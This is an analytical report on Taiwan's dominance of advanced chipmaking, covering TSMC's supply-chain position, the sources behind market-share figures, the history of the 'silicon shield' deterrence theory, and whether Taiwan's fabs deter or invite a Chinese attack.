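# Taiwan's concentration of advanced chip fabrication and the silicon shield debate

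## What does Taiwan make, and why is so little of it made elsewhere?

Taiwan is a self-governing island of about 23 million people, separated from China by a strait roughly 130 kilometres wide at its narrowest. Its factories make most of the world's most advanced logic chips, the processors that run programs, including nearly all those used to train and run leading AI models. Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) does almost all of this work. The People's Republic of China claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The "silicon shield" is the claim that dependence on Taiwan's chips, including China's own dependence, discourages such an attack.

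The dispute dates from 1949, when the government of the Republic of China lost a civil war to the Communists and retreated to Taiwan. The People's Republic has never governed the island, and only about a dozen states have formal diplomatic relations with Taiwan's government. The United States moved its recognition to Beijing in 1979, but a law passed that year commits it to supplying Taiwan with defensive weapons. Washington deliberately leaves open whether American forces would fight for the island. This policy, which officials call "strategic ambiguity", is meant to discourage both a Chinese attack and a Taiwanese declaration of independence.

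Deterrence by punishment means threatening an attacker with harm that would follow even if the attack succeeded, such as sanctions or the loss of chips that the attacker's own industries need. Deterrence by denial means making the attack likely to fail, for example with sea mines and anti-ship missiles.

### From design to server

Nvidia, the American company that sells most AI chips, designs its Blackwell data-centre processors in California with specialised software. According to Akimitsu's study of concentration along the AI supply chain (*Artificial Intelligence*, 2026), the three largest suppliers of such software hold 74 percent of the market. Nvidia owns no chip factory, so it sends each finished design to TSMC in Taiwan, which turns it into a set of masks, the stencils for the chip's many layers.

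TSMC starts with a wafer, a polished disc of silicon 30 centimetres across, often from a Japanese supplier. Inside the fab (chip factory), machines coat the wafer with light-sensitive material, project a pattern onto it, etch along the pattern and lay down new material. They repeat this cycle for three months or more to build up the chip's layers.

The finest layers of a chip need an extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machine. It fires a laser at droplets of molten tin tens of thousands of times a second to produce light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres (millionths of a millimetre). Mirrors steer that light onto the wafer. The previous generation of machines uses light with a wavelength of 193 nanometres. A fab can draw very fine lines with these older machines by exposing one layer several times, but each extra exposure takes time and adds chances for error. Only ASML, a Dutch company,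 makes EUV machines, and the Dutch government has not let it ship any to China.

The processor also needs memory close by, or it would spend much of its time waiting for data. A Blackwell processor has eight stacks of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) beside it. Three firms make HBM: SK Hynix and Samsung, both South Korean, and Micron, an American firm with large memory fabs in Taiwan.

TSMC then places the processor dies (the individual chips cut from the wafer) and the memory stacks side by side on a layer of fine wiring, and mounts the assembly on a base. This is advanced packaging, and TSMC's main version for AI chips is CoWoS, short for "chip on wafer on substrate". Akimitsu, drawing on market research, attributes about 90 percent of it to TSMC. Packaging can be a bottleneck. On TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), held in July, chief executive C.C.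 Wei said that packaging capacity was so tight "that now it limits my customers' growth". The finished modules go to server builders such as Foxconn and Quanta, which are also Taiwanese but assemble some of their servers in Mexico and the United States.

Taiwan is therefore one chokepoint among several. Akimitsu compares the steps on the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, which adds up the squares of the firms' market shares, so a monopoly scores 10,000. American antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated if it scores above 1,800. Design software scores 2,030, HBM 4,174, packaging 8,100 and EUV machines 10,000. The index doesn't measure how quickly the loss of a supplier would disrupt production. If ASML stopped shipping machines, fabs could keep making chips with the ones they have, at least until those needed parts and servicing. A halt at TSMC's fabs would cut off the flow of new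 AI chips within months.

### What a process name means

Chipmakers name each generation of manufacturing technology after a length. TSMC's N3 is its "3-nanometre" process and N2 its "2-nanometre" one. Decades ago the number matched a real dimension of the transistor, the tiny switch from which all logic chips are built, but it no longer does. The closest wires on an N3 chip are more than 20 nanometres apart, measured centre to centre. The name now indicates little more than that N2 comes after N3 and packs in more transistors or uses less power.

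The gains from one generation to the next are moderate. TSMC plans to produce A14, the successor to N2, in volume from 2028. It expects A14 to run 10 to 15 percent faster than N2 at the same power, or to use 25 to 30 percent less power at the same speed, with close to 20 percent more transistors in the same area. Buyers of AI chips pay heavily for these gains because electricity and cooling limit how much computing fits in a data centre.

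Intel's 18A and Samsung's SF2 both compete with TSMC's N2, but the companies do not base these process names on a common measurement. This makes any statistic that sorts fabs by nanometres less reliable.

### Why copying takes years

A rival with enough money can buy EUV machines from ASML. It then has to learn to get working chips out of them. The share of dies on a wafer that work is the yield, and the simplest textbook model of it is

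Y = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the die and D is the average number of fatal defects per unit of area. Suppose a fab leaves 0.1 fatal defects per square centimetre. A phone processor of one square centimetre then yields about 90 percent, while a large AI die of eight square centimetres yields about 45 percent. Now double the defects. The phone chip drops to 82 percent, which a customer might live with. The AI die drops to 20 percent. Designers soften the blow by adding spare circuits and switching off faulty ones, so real AI chips do better than the formula suggests. Still, a fab that is slightly worse at controlling defects is a great deal worse at making big AI chips.

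Engineers reduce defects by tracing their causes, one at a time, through many hundreds of steps. This takes large numbers of wafers, and the company with the most customers has the most wafers. Liao (2026), an economist at a Taiwanese research institute, argues in *Chip competition is getting fierce* that the hard part is repeating a working prototype every day on every wafer. He attributes TSMC's advantage to how it fits customers' demands, machines, packaging and process control together. This is an opinion piece by a sympathetic observer, but the market shares below suggest he is not badly wrong.

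Wei said on the July call that developing a new process, building the capacity and reaching high volume now takes five to seven years, with "no shortcuts". Customers are also slow to switch, because a chip designer has to fit its design to one foundry's process, run test chips and reserve capacity years ahead. Wei repeated a customer's remark that choosing a chipmaker is not like buying milk at a 7-Eleven, where an unhappy shopper can walk to the next store. He has an obvious interest in saying so, but Intel and Samsung have had money, machines and government backing for years and have not caught up, which supports his account.

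TSMC also benefits from geography, because its main fabs stand in a few science parks along Taiwan's west coast, close to one another and to suppliers of chemicals, parts and repairs. Engineers can reach a faulty machine in hours. TSMC is also converting some of its 5-nanometre machinery in Taiwan to 3-nanometre work and shifting capacity among its 7-, 5- and 3-nanometre lines as demand changes, which is far easier when fabs are close together than when they are overseas. The company had more than 91,000 employees in 2025, and their experience is harder to move abroad than machinery. TSMC is building 13 more leading-edge and packaging fabs in Taiwan, in addition to its large programme in Arizona.

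### How TSMC got ahead

Taiwan's government set out to build a chip industry in the 1970s. It founded a public laboratory, the Industrial Technology Research Institute, in 1973, and in 1976 it persuaded the American company RCA to transfer its chipmaking technology. The institute sent engineers to train at RCA, then built a demonstration factory in Taiwan that soon achieved better yields than RCA's own plants. In 1980 the institute spun off United Microelectronics Corporation (UMC) from that work.

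In the mid-1980s the government recruited Morris Chang, a veteran of the American firm Texas Instruments, to run the institute and build a larger venture, which opened in 1987 as TSMC. Private investors hesitated to fund it, and Texas Instruments and Intel both turned Chang down. Philips, the Dutch electronics company, put in $58 million along with its production technology and patents, for a stake of about 27 percent. A government development fund supplied roughly 48 percent of the starting capital, and officials pressed some of Taiwan's wealthiest families for much of the rest.

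Chang's company, TSMC, was a foundry, meaning it made chips only to other companies' designs. At the time most chip firms both designed and manufactured chips, so a small designer who needed a factory had to hand its plans to a competitor. TSMC did not compete with its customers. Firms without factories, such as Nvidia, multiplied, and their orders paid for TSMC's next fabs. Smartphones then brought enormous volumes. Apple split production of the main processor for its 2015 iPhone between Samsung and TSMC, and afterwards used only TSMC.

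Each new process cost more than the last, and companies dropped out. The Hoover Institution's *Silicon Triangle* (2023) recounts how UMC and the US-based GlobalFoundries chose to stop competing at the leading edge. That left TSMC, Samsung and Intel as the only firms with commercial-scale fabs for logic chips below 10 nanometres. Intel had led the industry for decades, but its 10-nanometre process ran years late in the second half of the 2010s, and TSMC overtook the company.

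### Where "over 90 percent" comes from

Officials and journalists often repeat that Taiwan makes over 90 percent of the world's most advanced chips. The figure usually comes from *Strengthening the Global Semiconductor Supply Chain*, a report by the consulting firm BCG and the Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA), the American trade body. The report placed 92 percent of the world's capacity for logic chips below 10 nanometres in Taiwan and the other 8 percent in South Korea. In slides of the same title, Varas and Varadarajan (2021) credit their capacity data to a database of fabs maintained by SEMI, another industry association. The figure is for 2019, the year SIA (2021) gives for its matching statement that the United States had none of this capacity.

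The 92 percent figure is Taiwan's share of the world's capacity to process wafers below 10 nanometres, counted by where the fabs are located. According to the Hoover Institution, such processes accounted for less than 5 percent of world manufacturing capacity in 2019. The figure excludes a process that Intel was then beginning to use for volume production, because Intel called it "10 nanometre", although it packed in about as many transistors per square millimetre as TSMC's 7-nanometre process.

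Akimitsu's paper, dated August 2026, still gives Taiwan 92 percent of leading-edge logic fabrication in a table labelled as 2025 market figures, but it cites a 2021 report by BCG and the SIA for that number. Their later study, *Emerging Resilience in the Semiconductor Supply Chain* (Varadarajan, Koch-Weser and colleagues, 2024), put Taiwan at 69 percent of capacity below 10 nanometres in 2022 and South Korea at 31 percent. Samsung had added lines in the meantime, though a drop of 23 points in three years probably also reflects how analysts classify individual fabs. The same study projected that the American share would rise from zero in 2022 to 28 percent in 2032, as I-Connect007's *America Projected to Triple Semiconductor Manufacturing Capacity by 2032* reported.

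No comparable count of capacity by country seems to exist for 2025 or 2026, but there are more recent figures for revenue. The research firm TrendForce estimates in *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) that TSMC took 72.5 percent of the world's foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, and Counterpoint Research puts the share at 73 percent in *Global Semiconductor Foundry Market Share*. Both figures cover chips of every generation made for outside customers, so they aren't directly comparable with BCG's count of capacity.

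| What the figure counts | Share | Period | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manufacturing capacity for all chips, by location | Taiwan, a little under 20% | 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| Logic capacity below 10 nm, by location | Taiwan, 92% | 2019 | BCG |
| Logic capacity below 10 nm, by location | Taiwan, 69% | 2022 | Varadarajan and colleagues |
| Foundry revenue, all processes, by company | TSMC, 72.5% | April–June 2026 | TrendForce |
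| CoWoS-type packaging for AI chips, by company | TSMC, about 90% | 2025 | Akimitsu |

Company revenues give a rough estimate of TSMC's current share of the leading-edge foundry market. TSMC earned $40.2 billion in the second quarter of 2026, and processes of 7 nanometres and finer brought in 77 percent of its wafer revenue. That comes to somewhat under $31 billion, because the total also includes packaging and other services. Samsung's foundry arm earned $3.26 billion from all its processes, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, earned a little over $3 billion. Even if all of Samsung's and SMIC's foundry revenue had come from processes of 7 nanometres or finer, TSMC would hold about four-fifths of the market. Both companies earn a good part of that revenue from older processes, so TSMC's true share is probably nearer 90 percent.

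This estimate excludes the processors that Intel makes for itself, and it describes TSMC, which now has some fabs in Arizona, rather than Taiwan. "Over 90 percent" is at most a mild exaggeration of TSMC's share of advanced foundry work, but no current data support it as the share of leading-edge capacity located in Taiwan in 2026.

### Samsung, Intel and SMIC in 2026

Intel and Samsung brought 2-nanometre-class chips to market before TSMC, but being first has mattered less than producing in volume. TechInsights' *McClean Report May 2026* (2026) records that Intel's Panther Lake and Samsung's Exynos 2600 were both on the market in the first quarter of 2026, while it expected the first device with a TSMC 2-nanometre chip only in the third. TSMC's 2-nanometre process grew from 3 percent of its wafer revenue in the second quarter to 8 percent in the third, as 黃 (2026) reported in *台積電財報》Q3稅後純益達7,630億、EPS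 29.43元 2奈米營收占比來到8%*. On quarterly revenue of $46.7 billion, that 8 percent is more than $3 billion, about as much as Samsung's entire foundry business took in during the previous quarter.

Samsung is second in the foundry market with 5.9 percent. Its revenue is growing, but more slowly than its competitors'. According to Counterpoint Research, Samsung's main target is better yields on its 2-nanometre process. Liao thinks Samsung could become TSMC's most credible challenger because it makes both high-bandwidth memory and logic chips and packages them itself. But he expects the big AI chip designers to stay with TSMC if Samsung's yield problems persist.

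Intel, the American candidate for making advanced chips at home, has the strongest political support. It manufactures its own processors on 18A and wants outside customers for that process and the next, 14A. Liao thinks Intel's difficulty is execution, including yields, steady delivery and winning the confidence of customers who would have to commit years in advance. Wei said in July that he would welcome other firms' packaging technology, including Intel's, because it would relieve TSMC's packaging bottleneck and let TSMC sell more wafers. Intel could therefore win a real share of AI chip packaging while the processor dies inside those packages still came from Taiwan. Rapidus, Japan's state-backed newcomer, is trying to jump straight to 2 nanometres and has not yet produced chips on a large scale.

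SMIC ranks third with 5.4 percent, close behind Samsung, after its revenue rose 20 percent in one quarter. TrendForce attributes the growth largely to customers buying parts for personal computers and notebooks early, and to the supporting chips used around AI processors, so the ranking overstates how near SMIC is to the leading edge. As of 2022, it had generally not produced chips below 10 nanometres commercially, with one disputed exception, a cryptocurrency-mining chip. Since 2023 it has made 7-nanometre-class processors for the Chinese company Huawei, including AI chips. Without EUV machines, it has to expose the finest layers several times, which causes extra defects that reduce yields most on large AI dies.

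## What does the silicon shield theory claim?

The phrase "silicon shield" is older than TSMC's technical lead. Most writers credit it to Craig Addison, a Hong Kong journalist who had edited the trade magazine *Electronic Business Asia*. His article *A 'Silicon Shield' Protects Taiwan From China* ran in the International Herald Tribune in September 2000, when Washington was debating a missile shield for East Asia. Addison argued that Taiwan's electronics industry already protected it, because an attack would cut off a large part of the world's supply of computers and networking equipment and wipe trillions of dollars off the value of technology companies. He thought the United States would probably fight to prevent that, so China would "have to think long and hard" before attacking. He expanded the argument into a book the following year.

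### Computers and Kuwait's oil

Addison modeled his argument on the Gulf War. Iraq invaded Kuwait in August 1990, and an American-led coalition drove it out early the next year. He believed the coalition's talk of defending a small country hid a stronger motive, keeping Kuwaiti oil flowing. He argued that Taiwan's electronics would give the United States a similar motive to defend the island.

He grew more confident as the book's publication approached. In 2000 he called American action "highly probable". In May 2001, previewing the book in the Taipei Times (2001), he called it "certain" and pointed out that President George W. Bush had just said American forces would protect the island. He also named people he said would press Bush to do so, including Michael Dell, a fellow Texan whose computer company had bought $4.5 billion of parts from Taiwan the year before.

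The comparison with Kuwait is less reassuring than Addison suggested. By his own account, Saddam Hussein invaded because he had concluded that Western countries would not interfere. Kuwait's oil led other countries to rescue it but did not prevent the invasion. A shield only deters an attacker who believes beforehand that others will intervene. China also has hundreds of nuclear weapons, whereas Iraq had none. Iraqi troops set fire to hundreds of oil wells as they left, but crews put out the last fires within the year, and replacing a wrecked fab would take much longer.

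In 2000 Taiwan mostly made hardware. Addison ranked it fourth in the world in semiconductors and third in information technology equipment, behind the United States and Japan, counting equipment that Taiwanese companies built in China. Jeremy Chiang, a Taiwanese technology researcher who has read the book's manuscript, is right that the argument rested on market share rather than on a technology nobody else had. In the early 2000s the big computer brands bought 95 to 100 percent of their notebooks from Taiwanese manufacturers. But Chiang goes a little far when he says on USIP's *'Silicon Shield'*, a 2024 podcast episode from the United States Institute of Peace, that the "silicon" meant computers and had nothing to do with TSMC. Addison listed TSMC among the companies an attack would hit, and he estimated that more than 300 American chip designers got over half their wafers from Taiwanese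 foundries.

### How Addison revised the theory

Addison (2022), in *The Evolution of Taiwan's Silicon Shield*, recalls that within a decade of his book on the silicon shield, much of Taiwan's electronics production, including laptop assembly, had moved to China, though Taiwanese companies still owned it. The United States would hardly go to war over Taiwan to protect laptop factories on the Chinese mainland, so in his 2009 documentary he argued instead that China would hold back because an attack would wreck its own economy. Andy Grove, the former head of Intel, called this "the computing equivalent of mutually assured destruction", borrowing the Cold War idea that neither superpower would launch its nuclear weapons because both would perish. Losing the chips would cause a severe recession, which is a weaker deterrent than nuclear destruction.

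Addison's memory of his first version is not entirely reliable. He now writes that Taiwan made "90 per cent of the world's IT products" at the time, which is impossible for a country he had ranked third, though he may have been thinking of particular products. The idea of Chinese self-restraint was not new in 2009 either. Introducing papers from a December 2000 US Army War College conference, Scobell and Wortzel wrote that it was widely believed China would not use force. They wrote that one of the two usual reasons given was that China's leaders knew the economic cost would be unacceptable.

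The documentary also hints that the shield worked in 1995 and 1996, when China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan but did not invade. Lee Teng-hui, Taiwan's president during that crisis, gives a different explanation in the film. He says that China's leader, Jiang Zemin, was new and insecure, that the army wanted to send Taiwanese voters a message, and that nobody in Beijing intended to invade. The reviewer for the Taipei Times (2009) found Lee more convincing and noted that Addison had interviewed no Chinese officials. If Lee is right, the crisis is not evidence for the shield, because China would not have invaded even without it.

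By 2022 Addison thought that both versions still applied "in their own way". He also acknowledged the worry that the chip industry might instead make a forcible takeover more likely. He recalled an interview from the 2009 film in which the Taiwanese chip executive Chih-Yuan Lu compared the industry to jade. Lu said that someone who carries valuable jade and cannot defend himself attracts robbers, and that in a struggle the parties may break the jade to keep it from each other.

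Wu Jieh-min, a sociologist at Taiwan's national academy, Academia Sinica, has since proposed a "Silicon Shield 2.0". He presented it at a security forum in Taipei, as the Taipei Times (2024) reported, and The Diplomat's *Silicon Shield 2.0* also makes the argument. In this version, TSMC's fabs in Arizona, Japan and Germany extend Taiwan's influence by tying rich democracies more closely to Taiwanese companies. Wu also acknowledges that a broken supply chain would probably hurt the United States and its allies more than China, which is a difficulty for the 2009 version.

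### From "shield" to "indispensable"

President Tsai Ing-wen took up the phrase two decades after Addison, in an October 2021 article in the American journal *Foreign Affairs*. *President Tsai publishes article in Foreign Affairs on Taiwan's democracy* (Taiwan's Presidential Office, 2021) gives the text, in which she calls the chip industry "a 'silicon shield' that allows Taiwan to protect itself and others" from authoritarian regimes that try to disrupt supply chains. This is vaguer than Addison's claim, since Tsai did not write that chips would stop an invasion.

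Her own economy ministry was already more cautious. The minister, Wang Mei-hua, had said that September that the industry seemed to be connected to national security, but the ministry then played the theory down, the Taipei Times (2022) reported. It preferred to speak of Taiwan's "important position in the global supply chain", and added that China had wanted to control Taiwan for 50 years and that its aim "is not the semiconductor industry". TSMC's popular nickname, the "holy mountain range protecting the country", also had a more modest meaning for the company's founder, Morris Chang, who said he had used it to mean that Taiwan would struggle to create another company with TSMC's influence.

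Some politicians still use the word "shield" freely. Paul Liu, then the minister in charge of economic planning, told legislators in April 2025 that artificial intelligence had become another shield after semiconductors, and that he hoped to build one more from silicon photonics, which uses light to carry data between chips (Taipei Times, 2025). Here "shield" meant little more than an industry in which Taiwan is strong. The opposition Kuomintang uses the word in its older sense. When Washington asked Taiwan that autumn to move half its chip production to the United States, the Kuomintang legislator Hsu Yu-chen objected that this would weaken the silicon shield and deprive Taiwan of its strategic leverage, as CNN's John Liu reported in *Taiwan says it will resist pressure from Washington*.

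Under President Lai Ching-te, who took office in 2024, officials have tended to prefer the word "indispensable". Deputy Foreign Minister Francois Wu used it in December 2025 when he told reporters that Taiwan would try to keep the most advanced technology at home. He expected the United States to respond to an attack, but the interests he listed included peace and free navigation in the strait as well as chips (Taipei Times, 2025). The cabinet repeated the promise about technology after TSMC announced a further $100 billion of American investment (Focus Taiwan, *TSMC's most advanced technology to remain in Taiwan*, 2026). Lai said in October that the world would rely more on Taiwan as demand for AI grew (Focus Taiwan, *AI demand highlights Taiwan's semiconductor capabilities*, 2026).

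The softer vocabulary probably has a diplomatic purpose. *There is no such thing as a "silicon shield"* (2025), an opinion piece in the Taipei Times, complained that the phrase makes Taiwanese people look as if they were "holding the world hostage" and their friends look as if they cared more about chips than about 23 million people. Officials seem to have noticed the problem. At a trade show in September, Francois Wu told a French audience that Taiwan uses technology "to connect with the world, not to control it" (quoted in AsiaOne's *Taiwan flexes chip diplomacy muscles as it faces pressure*, 2026).

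These appeals are aimed mostly at Washington and other friendly governments. Foreign Minister Lin Chia-lung returned to *Foreign Affairs* in November 2026 to argue that the United States cannot win the AI race against China without Taiwan. China Money Network's *Taiwan Casts Itself as Essential U.S. Tech Partner in China AI Race* (2026) reports that the State Department responded by praising Taiwan's trade, its democracy and TSMC's investment in Arizona. That response fell well short of a promise to fight for Taiwan.

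### Two reasons China might hold back

Addison's two versions of the theory rely on different mechanisms, and either could work without the other. Beijing is deterred in one by fear for its own chip supply, and in the other by fear that the United States would fight to protect American supply.

China's fear of losing its own chip supply is a form of deterrence by punishment, and nobody has to decide to impose the punishment if the fighting itself stops the fabs. For this deterrence to work, China must depend on Taiwanese chips and have no adequate substitute, war must be likely to cut the supply, and China's leaders must care enough about the loss to weigh it against what they would gain.

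China still gets about 36 percent of its imported chips from Taiwan, according to the online magazine Domino Theory, but American export controls make it hard for Chinese firms to buy TSMC's most advanced ones. Jason Hsu, a former Taiwanese legislator, told the magazine that the silicon shield argument fitted the years around 2000 better, when China needed Taiwanese help to build up its technology industry and TSMC was eager to expand there. The threat of losing advanced chips in a war cannot deter China if it already cannot buy them. A December 2022 commentary in the Taipei Times warned that cutting China off from advanced chips completely could leave it "with nothing to lose by invading". "Nothing" is too strong, because China would still lose the older chips its factories use, but a complete cutoff does seem likely to weaken the deterrent.

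It is harder to judge whether China's leaders would mind enough to be deterred. Chien-Huei Wu, a researcher at Academia Sinica, told Domino Theory that China would invade out of nationalism or national pride, whatever happened to TSMC. Mark Liu, TSMC's chairman until 2024, said that semiconductors would neither cause China to invade nor stop it from invading (it "will not not invade Taiwan because of semiconductors"). A Taipei Times editorial (2023) took Liu to be rejecting both the shield and the idea that TSMC puts Taiwan in danger. Matt Pottinger, a former American deputy national security adviser, dismissed the shield outright, according to Focus Taiwan's *'Silicon shield' can't help Taiwan deter China* (2023). William Perry, who was defence secretary during the 1996 crisis, said in Addison's film that the shield raises the stakes but is not an absolute deterrent. Perry's version is the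 easiest to defend, since it only requires Beijing to treat the chips as one reason among several not to invade.

American intervention would make an invasion more likely to fail, which is deterrence by denial, and would also make the war more damaging for China. For this to deter Beijing, it is the United States that must depend on Taiwan's chips and lack a substitute. An American president must also think the supply is worth a war with a nuclear power, and Beijing must believe that the president thinks so.

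American dependence is easy to establish, since Taiwan makes nearly all leading AI chips. A senior Pentagon official told the Senate in December 2021 that semiconductors were a key reason Taiwan's security mattered to the United States. But Roger Chifeng Liu, in *Beyond the Silicon Shield*, cautions that economic dependence does not automatically produce a reliable military commitment. Denny Roy of the East-West Center, a research institute in Honolulu, explains why in Asia Times. If Washington already considers Taiwan worth defending for other reasons, such as its position among American allies, chips add to the case. If it does not, securing the chip supply becomes a separate problem, and building fabs at home may look cheaper than a war.

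In *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*, Goldstein (2026) argues that protecting TSMC's factories could never justify American intervention. This is a claim about what Washington should do, but he also fears that economic interests might drag the United States into a war anyway, which implies that the shield has some force. A Chinese planner could draw the same conclusion.

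Timing is also a problem for the theory, because chips give the United States a stronger reason to deter a war than to keep fighting one. Once the fabs have stopped, fighting on might not restart them, and heavy fighting near the science parks could destroy them. Beijing might therefore expect American interest in a rescue to fade after the first weeks. US Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick raised a different doubt in 2025 when he asked, if Taiwan makes 95 percent of the advanced chips, "how am I gonna get it to protect you?" Roy reasonably answers that an F-35 fighter takes 18 months to build and a Tomahawk cruise missile two years, so a chip shortage would slow the replacement of weapons without stopping the forces that already have them.

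### A worked example

A small calculation shows how the two mechanisms combine, and how a motive to seize the fabs could undo them. The numbers are illustrative; nobody has measured these quantities. Suppose China attacks if

p × V − W − L + p × G > 0

where zero is the value it places on leaving things alone. V is the value of taking Taiwan, set at 100, and W is the cost of the war, set at 45. L is what China loses when Taiwanese chips stop arriving, whether it wins or not. G is what it gains from capturing usable fabs, which it gets only if it wins. The chance of winning, p, depends on the probability q that the United States fights:

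p = 0.8 − 0.5q

So China has an 80 percent chance if the Americans certainly stay out and a 30 percent chance if they certainly fight.

| Assumptions | q | p | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chips play no part | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60 − 45 | +15, China attacks |
| China would lose chips (L = 10) | 0.4 | 0.6 | 60 − 45 − 10 | +5, China attacks |
| Chips also make the United States likelier to fight | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 − 45 − 10 | −5, China is deterred |
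| China also expects to capture usable fabs (G = 20) | 0.6 | 0.5 | 50 − 45 − 10 + 10 | +5, China attacks |

Neither mechanism has to deter China alone. In this example, the loss of chips lowers the value of attacking by 10 points, which is not enough to deter an attack, and the higher risk of American intervention lowers it by another 10. But the prospect of capturing working fabs raises it by 10, because China has a 50% chance of gaining fabs worth 20. That gain exactly cancels the loss of supply, and would exceed it if China were more confident of winning. Because the same fabs both discourage and encourage an attack, a larger chip industry does not necessarily make Taiwan safer.

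The last row is still lower than the first (+5 against +15), so the fabs have made an attack less attractive on balance, but China attacks anyway. The belief that chips discourage war and the belief that the seizure motive could tip the decision might both be right about the same case.

Chips change China's decision here only because it is close. If the value of Taiwan were raised to 200, China would still attack in the third row, where the shield is strongest, because the result would be +45. If the cost of war were raised to 80 instead, the first row would fall to −20. Adding a gain of 20 from captured fabs, with no chip losses, would raise that only to −8, so China still would not attack.

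The formula leaves out that American intervention would raise the cost of the war as well as lower the chance of success, and that China might see a benefit in depriving its rival of chips even if it captured none. It also assumes that China values leaving things alone at zero. Roy thinks that any Chinese leader would go to war if convinced that Taiwan was moving towards permanent separation and that no other recourse remained. If such a leader valued waiting at −20, an attack worth −5 would look like the better choice, and the shield in the third row would fail even though the fabs had not changed.

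## Do the fabs give China a reason to attack?

China buys more of Taiwan's chips than any other country does. Taiwan exported $184 billion of semiconductors in 2022, according to the US International Trade Commission, and 58 percent of them, worth about $107 billion, went to China and Hong Kong. A war would put that trade at risk, which is the argument that the fabs deter an attack. The argument that they invite one depends on what China might hope to gain by seizing them or halting their production.

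### How much China depends on Taiwanese chips

China's share of Taiwan's chip exports has been falling. *The Silicon Shield Erosion*, from the Swedish security institute ISDP, puts it at 61.2 percent in 2020 and 53.8 percent in 2023. Voronoi, a site that publishes data charts, shows a steeper drop, from an average of 57 percent in 2017–2022 to 30.9 percent in 2025, while the American share rose from 4 percent to 29.7 percent. But Voronoi counts chips together with "data processing units", a category that appears to include the AI servers Taiwan now ships to the United States in very large numbers. Those shipments would reduce China's share of the combined total even if China bought as many chips as before. For chips alone, *How Does Semiconductor Trade Work?* (Miller, 2025) reports that over half of Taiwan's exports still go to China.

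Taiwan's share of China's chip imports matters more for deterrence. Domino Theory's figure, quoted earlier, was 36 percent. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Has the Shield Become a Snare?* puts it as high as 60 percent, which can hardly be right. China imported $425.4 billion of chips in 2025, according to World's Top Exports' *China’s Top 10 Imports*, and 60 percent of that would be about $255 billion. Taiwan's total exports to China and Hong Kong were only $170.68 billion that year, according to finance ministry data reported in Chinascope's *CNA*. The 60 percent figure is probably China's share of Taiwan's chip exports, not Taiwan's share of China's chip imports. Even 36 percent looks high compared with Taiwan's own records, though Chinese customs officials count goods by country of origin, so their figures include Taiwanese chips that arrive through third countries.

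Many of these chips leave China again inside iPhones and computers that factories there assemble and sell worldwide. Trade statistics don't show the re-exported share, because customs officers record a phone without counting the chips inside it. For a sense of scale, Miller estimates that the United States imports about $40 billion of chips a year directly and roughly another $50 billion, net, inside finished goods from all countries.

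So the import figures overstate how many Taiwanese chips China itself uses. They overstate its exposure by less, because a halt in supply would idle Chinese assembly plants wherever the phones are sold. That part of the exposure is shrinking as the plants move. The share of Taiwanese companies' export orders produced in China and Hong Kong fell below 30 percent for the first time in 2025, according to Focus Taiwan's *Taiwan's 2025 domestic production of export orders hits record 52.9%* (2026).

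China is also making more of its own chips. Silverado Policy Accelerator (2025), an American policy group, projected that China's chipmaking capacity in 2025 would be nearly double Taiwan's. Chinese chip exports reached $256.75 billion in the first eight months of 2026, up 103.9 percent from a year earlier, according to the state-run Global Times (Ma, 2026, *China's semiconductor exports surge 103.9% in Jan-Aug*). Some of that increase reflects a worldwide shortage of memory chips, and most of the chips China makes are older types. China could therefore replace a growing part of what it buys from Taiwan, but not the most advanced chips.

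### Taking the fabs or stopping them

China might attack to seize working fabs, along with the engineers and know-how needed to run them. This motive only makes sense if China expects to win and expects the fabs to be usable afterwards, which is doubtful for reasons covered in a later section. An attacker with this motive would want a quick war and would try to keep missiles away from the science parks.

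The cut-off motive is the hope of depriving the United States of chips. China would not need to capture anything to do this. A blockade might be enough, as might a failed invasion that wrecked the power supply. But China would lose its own Taiwanese chips too, so the motive grows as the United States comes to depend more on those chips and China less. Voronoi's figures, though flawed, show trade moving in that direction.

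The formula from the previous section shows the difference. In the example where chips deterred China, an attack was worth −5 and the chance of winning was 50 percent. Captured fabs would have to be worth more than 10 to make attacking worthwhile, because China would get them only half the time. If China instead valued the damage to American computing at 6, and expected any serious war to cause it, the full 6 would count whether or not China won, and the attack would be worth +1.

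However, stopping the fabs would give Washington a new reason to fight, and an attack meant to stop them would be hard to disguise as anything else. This report later covers how the motive might work in a race to build powerful AI.

### What people in China have said about TSMC

The best-known Chinese call to take TSMC came from Chen Wenling, chief economist at the China Center for International Economic Exchanges, a think tank that China's top economic planning agency oversees. She spoke at a forum at Renmin University in Beijing on 30 May 2022, according to Chinascope's *China's Government Scholar*, and the transcript appeared in early June. The Taipei Times quoted her as saying "We must seize TSMC" in a passage about rebuilding China's supply chains.

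Chen said China "must recover Taiwan" if the West imposed "destructive sanctions" like those on Russia, which had invaded Ukraine three months earlier. Many retellings omit this condition. She argued that TSMC would help China survive the sanctions. This is a motive for seizing TSMC, but it applies only once China has lost access to foreign technology.

She also complained that TSMC was hurrying to build six factories in the United States, and said China must not let "all the goals of the transfer be achieved", as translated in TweakTown's *Chinese economist*. Of the Chinese statements, this comes closest to giving a motive for cutting off America's chip supply, but it is not very close, because wanting to stop a rival from acquiring fabs is different from wanting to destroy the ones it relies on.

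The other Chinese writer whom Western analysts cite is Chen Feng, a popular columnist for the news site Guancha. In December 2022 he called Taiwan's chip industry a potential "springboard" for transforming China's economy and escaping the middle-income trap, in which countries stop catching up with rich ones once their wages rise. McKinney (2024) quotes the column in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence* as evidence that influential Chinese think about Taiwan in terms of costs and benefits. McKinney teaches at the US Air War College and, with Peter Harris, made the 2021 "broken nest" proposal that Taiwan threaten to destroy TSMC's fabs if China invades. He may be right about how influential Chinese think, but the column's title translates roughly as "The dawn of peaceful unification with Taiwan is in fact quietly rising". Chen Feng was describing TSMC as a benefit of unification,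 not recommending a war to get it.

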